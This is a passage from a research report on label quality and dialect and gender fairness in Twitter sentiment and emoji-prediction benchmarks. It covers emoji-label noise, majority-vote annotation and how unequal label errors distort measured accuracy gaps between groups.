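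*Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (James, Christofilogiannis and colleagues, 2026) compared emoji with the words around them in 15,398 English tweets from a sarcasm dataset. It scored the words with VADER, a program based on a sentiment dictionary, and took a score for each tweet's main emoji from Kralj Novak and colleagues. The two scores agreed in direction in only 58.9% of the tweets. This is roughly the Moji task attempted with a dictionary, with a similarly poor result. The disagreement rate is not an error rate for emoji labels, because no one read the tweets to decide whether the words or the emoji better indicated the sentiment.

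### Emoji with more than one meaning

The 2015 study also shows how much label quality depends on the emoji. For each emoji, Kralj Novak and colleagues counted how often it occurred in tweets that their annotators had labeled negative, neutral or positive. The last column below gives the share of non-neutral cases to which a simple rule would assign the opposite sentiment.

| Emoji | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Label under a simple rule | Reversed labels |
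|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudly crying face | 44% | 22% | 34% | Negative | 44% |
| Face with tears of joy | 25% | 29% | 47% | Positive | 35% |
| Clapping hands | 10% | 27% | 62% | Positive | 14% |
| Smiling face with heart-shaped eyes | 5% | 22% | 73% | Positive | 6% |
| Heart | 4% | 17% | 79% | Positive | 5% |

A list of hearts would produce few reversed labels, but a list that treats the loudly crying face as negative would produce many. Some people use that face for laughing until they cry, and others may use it when they are moved. The annotators recorded only sentiment, so their labels do not distinguish these two uses.

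Label noise can differ between groups simply because they use particular emoji at different rates, even if everyone uses each emoji in the same way. Suppose that the loudly crying face is wrong nearly half the time as a negative label and another emoji is wrong 5% of the time. If a group's negative labels come equally from the two, about a quarter of them will be wrong. If only a tenth of another group's negative labels come from the crying face and the rest come from the other emoji, about 9% will be wrong.

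#### Irony

When someone tweets "Great, another Monday" with a smile emoji, the complaint gets a positive label. Evidence suggests that looking for a clash between words and emoji would not reliably catch such tweets. Grover and Banati (2022), in *Understanding the Sarcastic Nature of Emojis with SarcOji*, combined five sarcasm datasets into 29,377 texts with emoji, most of them tweets and the rest Facebook posts. When they scored both words and emoji with VADER, the two had opposite sentiments in 12.9% of the sarcastic texts and 19.3% of the others. With the 2015 emoji scores, the figures were 21.4% and 22.8%.

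James and colleagues found that clashes were only about 5 percentage points more common in sarcastic tweets than in others. Their tweets come from one of the five datasets that Grover and Banati used, so the two results are not independent. In the Monday example, the word "great" matches the smile, and both are misleading.

The winking face with its tongue out was the most frequent emoji in 21.8% of Grover and Banati's sarcastic texts and in fewer than 1% of the others. It has a positive score in the 2015 ranking (0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1), so a rule based on that ranking would label many sarcastic texts as happy. The 21.8% figure may be largely due to how the original researchers collected their data. James and colleagues detected sarcasm almost perfectly in the dataset they used, and attribute this to unusually strong links between certain emoji and the sarcasm label.

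#### Differences between readers

Researchers who label emoji as positive or negative rely on their own reading, which other people may not share. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in emoji comprehension*, showed 24 emoji faces to 523 adults in the UK and China and asked which of six emotions each face represented. Women chose the intended emotion more often than men for happy, fearful, sad and angry faces, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. Older participants were less accurate than younger ones on surprised, fearful, sad and angry faces.

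The gender result is uncertain. Dalle Nogare, Cerri and Proverbio (2023), in *Emojis Are Comprehended Better than Facial Expressions, by Male Participants*, tested 96 university students and found that men were better than women at recognising emoji, especially negative ones. Both studies used isolated pictures rather than tweets, and both assumed that each emoji has a correct meaning, although an author can use a crying face for laughter without making a mistake.

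Differences in convention matter more for emoji labels than differences in accuracy. *Is there an intergenerational discrepancy in the comprehension and aesthetic preference regarding emoji usage?*, a study of the Chinese messaging service WeChat, found that middle-aged and elderly people often understood one emoji as "goodbye", while younger people frequently took it to express speechlessness or even the end of a friendship. A list of emoji labels compiled by one generation could therefore mislabel the other's messages.

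No published study seems to have measured whether AAE and SAE writers use the same emoji with different meanings. Elazar and Goldberg say that some emoji use is highly correlated with race, gender and age, but they give no figures. A group can also use an emoji more often without meaning anything different by it.

#### Change over time

In *Semantic Journeys*, Robertson et al. (2021) tracked the meanings of 348 emoji on Twitter from 2012 to 2018. For each month, they used a model of word use to find the words that appeared in contexts most similar to each emoji's. They treated a change in those words as a change in the emoji's meaning, and found that most emoji had stable meanings.

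The skull emoji was an exception. In 2012, the words most similar to it included *zombie*, *corpse* and *murder*. Variants of *lmao* ("laughing my ass off") joined them in 2013 and had replaced them by 2014, as people came to use the skull for dying of laughter. The tweets in Moji date from 2013, during this change. A rule that treated the skull as negative would have become less accurate over that year, and more quickly for whichever community adopted the new meaning first. Robertson and colleagues did not compare communities, so their results do not show which one adopted it first.

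The sentiment of newer emoji can shift just as fast. The pleading face appeared in 2018. *From Adoption to Adaption* (2024) reports that many of the tweets containing it that October were negative, and that a year later more were positive. The researchers suspect that people first used the face to express sadness and later to show that they were moved. Their evidence is again VADER scores and associated words rather than human judgements, but labelling recent tweets with an old emoji list carries the same risk.

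### Checks against human labels

The most direct test of an emoji label is to compare it with the judgement of someone who has read the tweet. Mabokela, Schlippe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision* for 7,000 tweets each in English and two South African languages, Sepedi and Setswana. They chose 12 negative, 10 neutral and 12 positive emoji whose meanings they considered clear. If a tweet contained emoji from more than one group, the majority determined its label, and tied tweets got no emoji label.

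| Language | Tweets with an emoji label | Agreement with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4,210 | 68.7% |
| Sepedi | 5,871 | 69.5% |
| Setswana | 3,249 | 66.1% |

Nearly a third of the emoji labels therefore differed from the human ones. The share of wrong labels in Moji could be different, because Mabokela and colleagues used three classes, and some of the disagreements must be between neutral and another class, which cannot occur in Moji. Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In the 2015 study, two people agreed on only 64.1% of tweets with emoji, so an emoji rule may agree with a person about as often as a second person would.

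The three agreement rates are within 3.4 percentage points of one another, which is mildly reassuring because it shows that one emoji list can work about equally well for different groups of writers. But the comparison covers three languages in one country, so it is weak evidence about whether the same holds for two dialects of English in another country.

*The emojification of sentiment on social media* (2021) is more favourable to the method. The researchers applied emoji and emoticon labels to SemEval tweets that already had human labels, and found that the two labels rarely had opposite sentiments. Some of the exceptions seemed to be ironic. When the method labelled a tweet positive or negative but annotators had called it neutral, the tweet was usually mildly positive or negative, so the researchers did not count the disagreement as noise. They had already used SemEval tweets to remove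 ambiguous emoticons from their list, so testing the list on the same source probably makes it look better than it would on new data.

Both studies suggest that the neutral class accounts for much of the disagreement. Moji has no neutral class, but its data can still include neutral tweets. Kralj Novak and colleagues' annotators labeled 28.6% of tweets with emoji as neutral, and a two-class rule labels such tweets happy or sad if their emoji is on its list.

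A more common defence of emoji labels is that they produce good classifiers. *On the Use of Emojis to Train Emotion Classifiers* (Hussien, Al-Ayyoub and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on many emoji-labelled sentences were more accurate than the same classifiers trained on a much smaller hand-labelled set. This is a good reason to use emoji labels for training, where random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but not to trust them in a test set, where a classifier that gives the right answer is marked wrong whenever the label is wrong.

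None of these checks compares AAE with SAE. No published study seems to have had people relabel Moji's tweets and reported the results by dialect, so the rate of label noise for each dialect is unknown.

### How unequal label noise creates a false gap

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies what the author meant in a share *a* of a group's tweets, and the emoji rule has flipped a share *r* of the labels. Assume for now that the flips have nothing to do with the classifier's errors. The classifier's answer then matches the label in two situations: when both are right and when both are wrong, since there are only two classes. This gives

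measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 85% for both groups. If 5% of the first group's labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 81.5%. If 20% of the second group's labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20, or 71%. The 10.5-point gap on the benchmark comes entirely from the difference in label errors.

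The formula can also be written as *a* − (2*a* − 1)*r*, so when the classifier is equally good for both groups, the false gap is (2*a* − 1) times the difference in label noise. This gap grows as the classifier improves, from zero for one that guesses to the full 15 points for a perfect one.

Label noise can also hide a real gap or reverse it. If the classifier were right about 80% of AAE tweets and 85% of SAE tweets, but 5% of the AAE labels and 20% of the SAE labels were wrong, its measured accuracy would be 77% on AAE and 71% on SAE, making it appear more accurate on AAE.

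The same arithmetic applies to the TPR gap. Let *r* be the share of tweets labelled sad whose authors were in fact happy, and suppose the classifier is right about 85% of both happy and sad tweets. Its measured TPR for tweets labelled sad is 81.5% in a group where *r* is 5% and 71% in a group where *r* is 20%. If the happy labels are all correct, there is no gap for happy tweets. A group that often uses a crying face for laughter could produce this pattern.

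Under the same assumptions, Elazar and Goldberg's 67.4% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 72% if 10% of the labels were wrong, and about 79% if 20% were.

#### When the classifier learns the same mistakes

It is doubtful that label flips in Moji are unrelated to the classifier's errors, because the same rule labels the training and test tweets. If people in one group often put a crying face after a joke, the training set will contain many jokes labelled sad. The classifier then learns to label such jokes sad, and its wrong answers count as correct because the test set has the same labelling errors.

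To see the effect, let the classifier match 85% of the correct labels and a share *c* of the flipped ones. Then

measured accuracy = 0.85(1 − r) + cr

true accuracy = 0.85(1 − r) + (1 − c)r

| Share of flipped labels that the classifier matches (*c*) | True accuracy, 5% noise | True accuracy, 20% noise | Measured accuracy, 5% noise | Measured accuracy, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (unrelated errors) | 85% | 85% | 81.5% | 71% |
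| 50% | 83.3% | 78% | 83.3% | 78% |
| 85% (mistakes fully learned) | 81.5% | 71% | 85% | 85% |

In the last row, the reverse of the first, the benchmark shows no gap, although the classifier misreads 29% of one group's tweets and 18.5% of the other's. The measured gap equals the true gap only when the classifier matches half of the flipped labels.

The row closest to Moji depends on why the labels are wrong. If an author taps the wrong emoji by accident, the text contains no sign of the error, so a classifier cannot learn it. But if a whole community uses an emoji in its own way, the community's vocabulary and spelling can help a classifier predict the error. Such clues are strong in this data, where a classifier could predict the dialect label from the text 84% of the time.

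The benchmark's scores cannot show the true performance gap between dialect groups, because very different true gaps can produce the same measured one. To estimate how often the emoji labels are wrong, speakers of each dialect would have to relabel a sample of the original tweets with the emoji restored. If their judgements were reliable, about 300 tweets from each group would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 20%.

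## Emoji prediction and who uses which emoji

An emoji-prediction program can do worse on one group's tweets, even though the task does not require anyone to decide whether a crying face means sadness or laughter. If two groups add different emoji to similar words, the program will tend to pick the emoji preferred by the group that wrote more of its training tweets.

### Twenty emoji and one right answer

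The 20 emoji in SemEval-2018 Task 2 are the most frequent in the US tweets that Barbieri and colleagues collected. The test tweets (May 2017 to January 2018) are newer than the training tweets (October 2015 to February 2017).

The red heart accounts for 21.6% of the test tweets, so a program that always predicts a red heart would be right that often. The official score is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for all 20 emoji. The program would score about 36 out of 100 on the red heart and zero on the other 19, for a macro F1 of about 1.8.

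The winning system, Tübingen-Oslo's, scored 35.99 with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, using short sequences of words and letters. Only six systems beat the organisers' simple baseline of 30.98. The best F1 any team achieved on an emoji ranged from 87.8 for the red heart to 9 for the hardest emoji. Systems did worse on emoji that look alike, such as the cameras with and without a flash, or the red heart and the rarer hearts. Predictions will probably be worse for people who usually use one of the rarer hearts than for those who usually use the red one.

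TweetEval uses the same test tweets but only a tenth of the training data. The best model Barbieri and colleagues tried in 2020 was RoBERTa, a general language model, further trained on 60 million tweets. It scored 31.6, not far above a support vector machine's 29.3. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 34.2 as the highest score on this task, which is still below the score of the 2018 winner, though that system had far more training data.

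*Understanding Textual Emotion Through Emoji Prediction* (2025) reports a macro F1 of 24 for a convolutional neural network, which looks for short patterns in the text. On 50,000 test tweets, the network correctly predicted 62% of the red hearts but only 6% of the smiling faces with heart-shaped eyes.

In SuperTweetEval's emoji task, a model has five guesses at which of 100 emoji a tweet's author used. The best model that Antypas and colleagues tested guessed correctly for 35.6% of tweets.

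It is hard to say how well people predict emoji. In 2017, Barbieri, Ballesteros and Saggion asked crowd workers to choose the best of five emoji for each tweet. The SemEval organisers write that the programs outperformed the people, while Hayati and Muis (2019), in *Analyzing Incorporation of Emotion in Emoji Prediction*, call the two comparable. Neither the organisers nor Hayati and Muis give the figures, and a choice among five emoji would not show how well people do on the 20-emoji task.

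### How DeepMoji learned from emoji

DeepMoji performs a similar task on a much larger scale. Felbo and colleagues trained it on 1.2 billion tweets, each containing at least one of 64 common emoji. Its bidirectional LSTM layers build one summary of a tweet from left to right and another from right to left. An attention mechanism then gives some words more weight than others, and the network assigns a probability to each of the 64 emoji.

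During training, a program compares these probabilities with the emoji the author typed, then adjusts the network slightly so that this emoji would get a higher probability next time. Over many tweets, the network learns which words, phrases and spellings go with which emoji.

Felbo and colleagues trained the network this way to make it useful for other tasks, then trained it further on sentiment, emotion and irony. The Moji studies skip this second stage and use the network's internal numbers as they are.

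This procedure does not separate what a tweet means from who wrote it. If a spelling is common in one community and that community favours a certain emoji, the spelling helps to predict the emoji, so training encourages the network to encode it. Later experiments on Moji tested how much can be inferred about authors' dialect from DeepMoji's numbers.

### Differences between women and men

The largest comparison of emoji use by gender comes from phone keyboard data rather than Twitter. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Through a Gender Lens*, analysed 401 million messages that 134,419 people in 183 countries typed with the Kika keyboard for Android between December 2016 and February 2017. The users stated their own gender, and 53% were women. The keyboard works in every app, so the data include private messages as well as social media posts.

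| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with at least one emoji | 7.96% | 7.02% |
| Users with emoji in more than 5% of their messages | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| Face with tears of joy, as a share of all emoji typed | 22.1% | 18.9% |
| Face emoji, as a share of all emoji typed | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| Heart emoji, as a share of all emoji typed | 17.6% | 19.4% |

Most of these differences are small. If women and men sent equal numbers of messages and a researcher kept only those with emoji, women would have written about 53% of the sample. The results for hearts go against the common expectation that women use them more, which is a good reason not to guess at such differences.

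Small differences in the use of many emoji can still indicate a person's gender. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on people who had sent at least 100 messages with emoji, using only how often and in what way they used each emoji. The best classifier correctly guessed the gender of 81.1% of the 7,500 test users, compared with 65.3% for always guessing "woman". The advantage was smaller for people who had sent fewer than 20 messages with emoji, at 60.8% compared with 54.8% for always guessing the more common gender. A tweet in the SemEval data has only one emoji, which reveals much less about the author's gender than a long history of emoji use does.

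Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pohl and colleagues that found more women than men used emoji in tweets. The Android differences run in the same direction, but their sizes may not carry over to US tweets.

### Skin tones and gendered emoji

Some emoji come in versions with different skin tones or genders. *How Gender and Skin Tone Modifiers Affect Emoji Semantics in Twitter* (Barbieri and Camacho-Collados, 2018) studies these versions in 22 million US tweets from October 2015 to January 2018. The table covers the 20 most frequent hand emoji.

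| Skin tone | Share of hand emoji | Raised fists among hand emoji of this tone |
|---|---|---|
| None (yellow) | 29.3% | 2.2% |
| Light | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Medium-light | 24.7% | 2.4% |
| Medium | 14.9% | 4.4% |
| Medium-dark | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Dark | 1.8% | 10.3% |

The raised fist makes up a much larger share of dark-toned hand emoji than of light-toned ones, which Barbieri and Camacho-Collados connect to the Black Power salute. But dark tones are so rare overall that the tweets contain only about 800 dark raised fists, compared with about 1,100 light ones. A program that learned from these counts alone would suggest a light fist more often than a dark one.

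The researchers also used a model of word use to find which emoji appear in similar contexts. Emoji with the "woman" modifier appeared in contexts similar to those of nail polish and selfies, and emoji with the "man" modifier in contexts similar to those of briefcases and handshakes. These associations describe the people the emoji depict. They do not show that women tweet about nail polish more than men do, since anyone can type either version.

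The skin tone of an emoji is somewhat better evidence about the author. Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater, cited in the SemEval paper by Barbieri and colleagues, compared the skin tones of emoji on Twitter with users' profile photos. The tones people chose mostly matched their photos, and people with darker skin in their photos used the modifiers more often. But a skin tone can't replace a dialect label, because it shows at most how an author looks or wants to appear.

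The emoji-prediction benchmarks barely cover who uses which emoji. The 20 English emoji in SemEval-2018 are hearts, faces and objects such as a Christmas tree, and none has skin-tone variants.

#### Skin tones inside language models

Language models can process emoji in every skin tone, but they may not treat them all alike. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) compares emoji2vec, an older set of numerical emoji representations, with the representations inside small open language models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

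One of their tests measured whether emoji of people in various roles, mostly professions, were closer to five "good" emoji or to five "bad" ones. Another used all emoji with skin tones and replaced the good and bad emoji with word lists from an established test of social stereotypes. The table compares light with dark skin. Scores can range from −2 to 2. A positive score means that light skin was closer to the positive side, and a negative score means that dark skin was closer.

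| Model | People in roles, good and bad emoji | All toned emoji, word lists |
|---|---|---|
| emoji2vec | −0.29 | 0.41 |
| Gemma | 1.61 | −0.30 |
| Llama | 1.22 | −0.47 |
| Mistral | −1.46 | 0.20 |
| Qwen | 1.66 | 0.24 |

Only Qwen favours light skin on both tests. The other four models favour light skin on one test and dark skin on the other, so whether any of them appears biased towards light skin depends on the test used. The word-list figures also average several different stereotypes, including ones about gender and age, and are much closer to zero for the four language models.

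A more concrete difference is how the models split emoji into tokens, the units of text they process. Mistral needs five tokens for the dark-skin modifier and two for each of the others, while the other three language models each use the same number for all five tones. Extra tokens make a message slower and more expensive to process, but they do not by themselves make the model misunderstand it. Li and colleagues gave the models emoji without surrounding text, so their results cannot show whether the models predict emoji less accurately for some authors.

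### How the larger group determines the prediction

A simple example shows how differences in emoji use can become an error gap. Suppose that people in two groups write exactly the same text. In group A, 60% add emoji 1 and 40% add emoji 2. In group B, 40% add emoji 1 and 60% add emoji 2. Group A supplies 80% of the data, so the share of these texts with emoji 1 is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

A program that sees only the text makes the fewest mistakes if it always predicts emoji 1.

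| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the program always predicts emoji 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy if the program knew the author's group | 60% | 60% |
| TPR for emoji 1 when it is always predicted | 100% | 100% |
| TPR for emoji 2 when emoji 1 is always predicted | 0% | 0% |

The groups are equally predictable, since a program that knew the author's group could predict the emoji correctly for 60% of the authors in each. The 20-point gap in accuracy arises because a program without that information has to make the same prediction for both groups, and the larger group determines that prediction.

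The TPR gap, the usual measure of fairness on Moji, is zero here because in both groups the program is right about everyone who chose emoji 1 and wrong about everyone who chose emoji 2. Group B has lower accuracy only because more of its members chose emoji 2. For a keyboard that suggests emoji, accuracy is the more relevant measure, because users notice how often the suggestion is the one they want. Reporting only TPR gaps could hide this difference in accuracy.

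Collecting equal amounts of data from each group would not close the accuracy gap. The two emoji would then be equally common, but whichever one the program chose, it would still be 20 percentage points more accurate for one group. Choosing between them at random would give both groups 50% accuracy, raising group B's but lowering group A's. Raising group B's accuracy to 60% without lowering group A's requires some information about the tweet's author.

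Real tweets often contain clues to the author's group, because groups differ in vocabulary and spelling as well as in emoji. A program trained on enough tweets from both groups could learn to predict emoji 2 when the wording is typical of group B. An author's earlier tweets could help too. One SemEval team found that information about individual users could improve predictions considerably, but the competition rules did not allow teams to use it.

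The 60/40 split is also much wider than the differences Chen and colleagues found between women and men. But their figures are averages over all kinds of messages, and women and men could differ more in the emoji they choose for a particular kind of text.

### When several emoji would do

Counting emoji 2 as a mistake may seem too strict if either emoji suits the text. If a benchmark accepted both, the program in the example would be right every time for both groups. Allowing five guesses, as SuperTweetEval does, has a similar effect, but it helps a group only if the group's preferred emoji is among the five.

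Hayati and Muis asked three raters to judge how well emoji fit 1,000 tweets from each of two datasets. For each tweet, the raters saw the author's own emoji and the predictions of two programs, without being told which was which. They gave 0 to an emoji that made no sense with the tweet, 1 to a reasonable one and 2 to a perfect fit.

| Source of the emoji | Original 2017 dataset | Expanded dataset |
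|---|---|---|
| The tweet's author | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| Program using words only | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| Program using words and detected emotion | 1.50 | 1.05 |

The raters liked the programs' emoji slightly better than the tweeters' own, although the difference in the expanded dataset could be due to chance. For the tweet "i saw a gif of mrs smith on twitter", all three raters gave the tweeter's emoji 0, while one program's choice, which exact matching would have counted as wrong, averaged 1.67.

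Hayati and Muis suggest that the programs did well because they choose more stereotypical emoji. Human ratings could therefore be unfair to a group with its own conventions, since raters who do not know that a community uses an emoji jokingly will mark it as senseless and prefer the majority's emoji. The raters were English-speaking students and young professionals, not all of them native speakers, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.12 on one dataset and 0.20 on the other, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Members of the author's own community would be better judges of whether an emoji fits.

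#### Scoring meaning instead of the exact emoji

*Semantics Preserving Emoji Recommendation with Large Language Models* (Qiu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that does not require raters for every tweet. A language model suggests three emoji for a tweet. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then classifies the tweet's sentiment and emotion and the author's stance, likely age group and likely gender. It does this twice, once with the author's emoji and once with the suggested ones. The score is the share of these five classifications that stay the same.

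On 5,039 tweets, GPT-4o's suggested emoji scored 79.2%, although its F1 for matching the exact emoji in the original tweets was only 9.0 out of 100. Three random emoji scored 72.7%. Most of the score evidently comes from the text, which stays the same whatever the emoji, so good suggestions score only a few points higher than meaningless ones.

The score is somewhat related to human judgement. Four researchers judged the meaning preserved in 85% of cases when all five classifications stayed the same, compared with 44% when only one stayed the same.

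Including age and gender in the score is harder to defend. An emoji can preserve a tweet's meaning and still lose points because it changes GPT-4o-mini's prediction of the author's gender to male. A system could gain points by suggesting stereotypically feminine emoji for tweets that sound as if a woman wrote them.

Qiu and colleagues also report how often the gender judgement stayed the same, with separate figures for tweets that GPT-4o-mini first attributed to men and those it first attributed to women.

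| Suggested emoji | First attributed to a man | First attributed to a woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's suggestions | 70.3% | 86.9% |
| Random emoji | 50.3% | 93.8% |

The difference between men and women probably arises because GPT-4o-mini associates many emoji with female authors, so adding three of them changes many "male" judgements to "female" and few the other way. The difference does not show that GPT-4o suggests worse emoji for men, because random emoji, which are chosen without regard to gender, produce an even larger one.

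Giving GPT-4o the author's supposed age and gender raised its overall score from 79.2% to 81.6%. Nearly all of the gain was in the age and gender judgements, while the scores for sentiment, emotion and stance barely changed. F1 for the exact emoji also rose, from 9.0 to 10.8, which fits the idea that knowing an author's group helps to predict their emoji. However, a GPT model had inferred the age and gender from the original tweet. If its input included the emoji, the inferred age and gender may have contained information about the right answer.

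### No benchmark scores by author group

SemEval-2018, TweetEval and SuperTweetEval do not report scores by author gender or dialect, so their results cannot show whether anything like the 60/40 example happens in practice. Qiu and colleagues provide the closest breakdown, but they group results by a language model's guesses about gender and measure whether those guesses change.

Researchers could calculate separate exact-match scores for women and men without new data, because Qiu and colleagues took their tweets from PAN18, a collection that includes each user's actual gender. Comparing dialects would be harder because the SemEval organisers shared the test tweets as plain text, without the ID numbers that would lead to users' accounts and locations. A dialect label would have to come from a tweet's wording, which is also the only information the programs have for predicting the emoji.

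## Sentiment labels given by human annotators

TweetEval's sentiment labels come from people who read the tweets, whereas Moji's come from emoji. A human reader may recognise a joke that an emoji rule would miss. But human labels depend on who the readers are, what they are asked to judge and how the organisers combine their votes.

### How SemEval-2017 produced its labels

Rosenthal and colleagues started with topics trending on Twitter, such as Donald Trump, Aleppo, the iPhone and vegetarianism. They downloaded tweets mentioning each topic, removed near-duplicates and kept the topics that still had at least 100 tweets. The SemEval test set is therefore mostly comments on news, products and celebrities. TwitterAAE was instead filtered to keep casual conversation, so a tool's SemEval score may be a poor guide to its accuracy on chat between friends.

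The training set also contains tweets from earlier editions, and those from 2016 went through another filter. Most tweets the organisers found that year were neutral. To reduce the imbalance, Nakov, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2016 Task 4*, discarded tweets without any strongly positive or negative word from the dictionary SentiWordNet. They acknowledge that this biases the data to some degree. The filter would have removed an AAE tweet whose only sentiment word was slang missing from the dictionary.

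At least five annotators on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, rated each tweet on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, once for the tweet overall and once for its attitude to the topic. The instructions included examples, some of which are debatable. One from 2016 mocks the British for undressing as soon as they see "a bit of sun". The organisers marked it positive overall and negative towards Britain, but a reader could reasonably call the whole tweet negative.

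The organisers ran pilot rounds and adjusted the instructions until the labels looked satisfactory. They also mixed in tweets with known answers as hidden tests, and rejected the work of annotators who missed many of them. In 2016, these tests came mainly from tweets on which earlier annotators had agreed most strongly. Such tests catch careless workers, but they can also exclude careful people who read certain tweets differently from the majority.

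The organisers combined the votes in two steps:

1. If three of five annotators chose the same point on the scale, that point became the label.
2. Otherwise, the organisers converted the votes to numbers from −2 to 2, averaged them and rounded the result. Averages tend to fall near zero, so they rounded away from zero at 0.4 and 1.4 instead of 0.5 and 1.5.

For the three-way task that TweetEval reuses, the two positive points count as positive and the two negative points as negative.

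Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, object that averaging annotators' votes labels controversial tweets as neutral. For example, two strongly positive votes, two strongly negative votes and one neutral vote average to "neutral", although four of the five annotators saw strong feeling in the tweet.

The rule could override a majority. If the votes are 2, 1, 1, −2 and −2, three of the five annotators consider the tweet positive, but no single point has three votes and the average is 0. This tweet would count as neutral if the organisers combined the votes before merging the points, but they do not make clear whether they did.

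In 2016, the year for which Nakov and colleagues give figures, all five annotators agreed on 13% of the 20,632 test tweets, and a smaller majority agreed on 48%. The labels for the remaining 38% had to be averaged. Many of those disagreements were probably between "positive" and "highly positive", which the three-way task does not distinguish, so the share of tweets without a three-way majority must be 38% or less.

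Before 2016, the organisers discarded tweets whose annotations had no majority, which were about half of those annotated. The 2017 training set therefore combines tweets from earlier years, which exclude these disputed cases, with tweets from 2016, which include them. The organisers removed no disputed cases from the test set.

### How often annotators agree

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) measures annotator agreement in the 1.6 million tweets from which Kralj Novak and colleagues also derived their emoji rankings. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones. The paper reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The version it uses treats confusing positive with negative as worse than confusing either with neutral.

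For English, alpha between annotators was 0.613. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels was above 0.6 in most of the 13 languages, and it was higher than their agreement with one another wherever the researchers could compare the two. This suggests that carelessness was not the only cause of disagreement, because careless annotators would contradict themselves about as often as they contradicted others.

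Two people labelled over 90% of the German tweets. Their self-agreement was 0.590 and 0.760, but agreement between German annotators was only 0.344. Each of the two was fairly consistent, so they probably applied different standards.

Mozetič and colleagues argue that agreement between human annotators sets an approximate ceiling for classifiers. Their Polish classifier stopped improving at 0.536, just below the human figure of 0.571. Their English classifier reached 0.516 after about 90,000 tweets and was still improving. The Bulgarian classifier slightly exceeded the human figure (0.378 compared with 0.367), so the ceiling is not strict. The researchers consider agreement below 0.4 too low to serve as a guide.

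Kenyon-Dean and colleagues studied tweets whose sentiment people disagree about. They collected 7,026 English tweets from North American time zones, and five CrowdFlower annotators labelled each one as objective, positive, negative or "complicated". They then trained a simple classifier on the tweets that a clear majority had labelled objective, positive or negative.

| Largest number of annotators who agreed | Share of tweets | Labelled objective | Classifier's macro F1 |
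|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 34.4% | 78% | 80.3 |
| Four | 29.7% | 63% | 68.0 |
| Three | 28.0% | 50% | 53.3 |
| Two or fewer | 7.9% | – | – |

Annotators agreed most on tweets that express no sentiment. One tweet that split them was "i am really missing the food my family makes rn", which two people called positive, two negative and one objective, and each reading makes sense.

The researchers conclude from the falling F1 scores that the disputed tweets must differ in kind from the others, so disagreement is not simply human error. This is plausible, but the classifier's score would also fall on some tweets if annotators had made more random mistakes on them. The higher self-agreement that Mozetič and colleagues found is better evidence for their conclusion.

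Offering a "complicated" label for difficult cases did not solve the problem. Only 62 tweets received a majority for it, and annotators mainly agreed on it when the feelings were clearly mixed, as in a tweet about an iPhone that was too big but likeable. In *NaijaSenti* (2022), a collection of tweets in Nigerian languages, annotators likewise agreed least on the "mixed" class.

These studies measure how consistently annotators label tweets, but five people can agree on a misreading. Measuring correctness would require an audit that re-examines the published labels and counts the mistakes. No such audit appears to have been published for the SemEval-2017 test set or TweetEval, let alone one that reports errors by dialect or gender. In the 2016 study, a simple check using repeated tweets found that agreement between the Spanish annotators was below 0.2, and the researchers concluded that the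 work on more than 250,000 Spanish tweets was largely wasted.

### What a majority vote removes

In the invented example below, five annotators label six tweets. Tweets 1 to 3 are playful insults between friends, in a style that only annotator E knows from personal experience. Tweets 4 to 6 are ordinary complaints, and each positive vote on them is a careless mistake.

| Tweet | A | B | C | D | E | Majority label |
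|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| 3 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| 4 | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 5 | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 6 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |

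Every tweet has four negative votes and one positive vote, so the published labels are identical. The vote totals would not distinguish E's consistent reading from the random slips either. A program that read the first three tweets as E does would be marked wrong on them.

This pattern is visible only when we know who gave each label, and most datasets contain only the combined label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) recommends that researchers publish individual labels and, where they can do so responsibly, information about the annotators' backgrounds.

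Quality checks could remove E's votes. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues required annotators to score at least 80% on hidden tests. If a quarter of the tests were tweets like the first three, and the majority's reading counted as correct, E could score at most 75%.

Majority voting can also widen the gap in label accuracy between groups. Suppose five annotators independently label each tweet positive or negative, and each is correct 80% of the time for one group's tweets and 60% of the time for another's. The majority label will be correct for 94% of the first group's tweets and 68% of the second's, so the gap grows from 20 points to 26.

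If most annotators misunderstand a type of tweet, adding more of them makes the majority label less accurate. When each annotator has a 40% chance of reading such a tweet correctly, the majority label is right 32% of the time with five annotators and 21% with fifteen. Adding annotators helps only if the new ones understand the tweets better.

### Annotators' backgrounds

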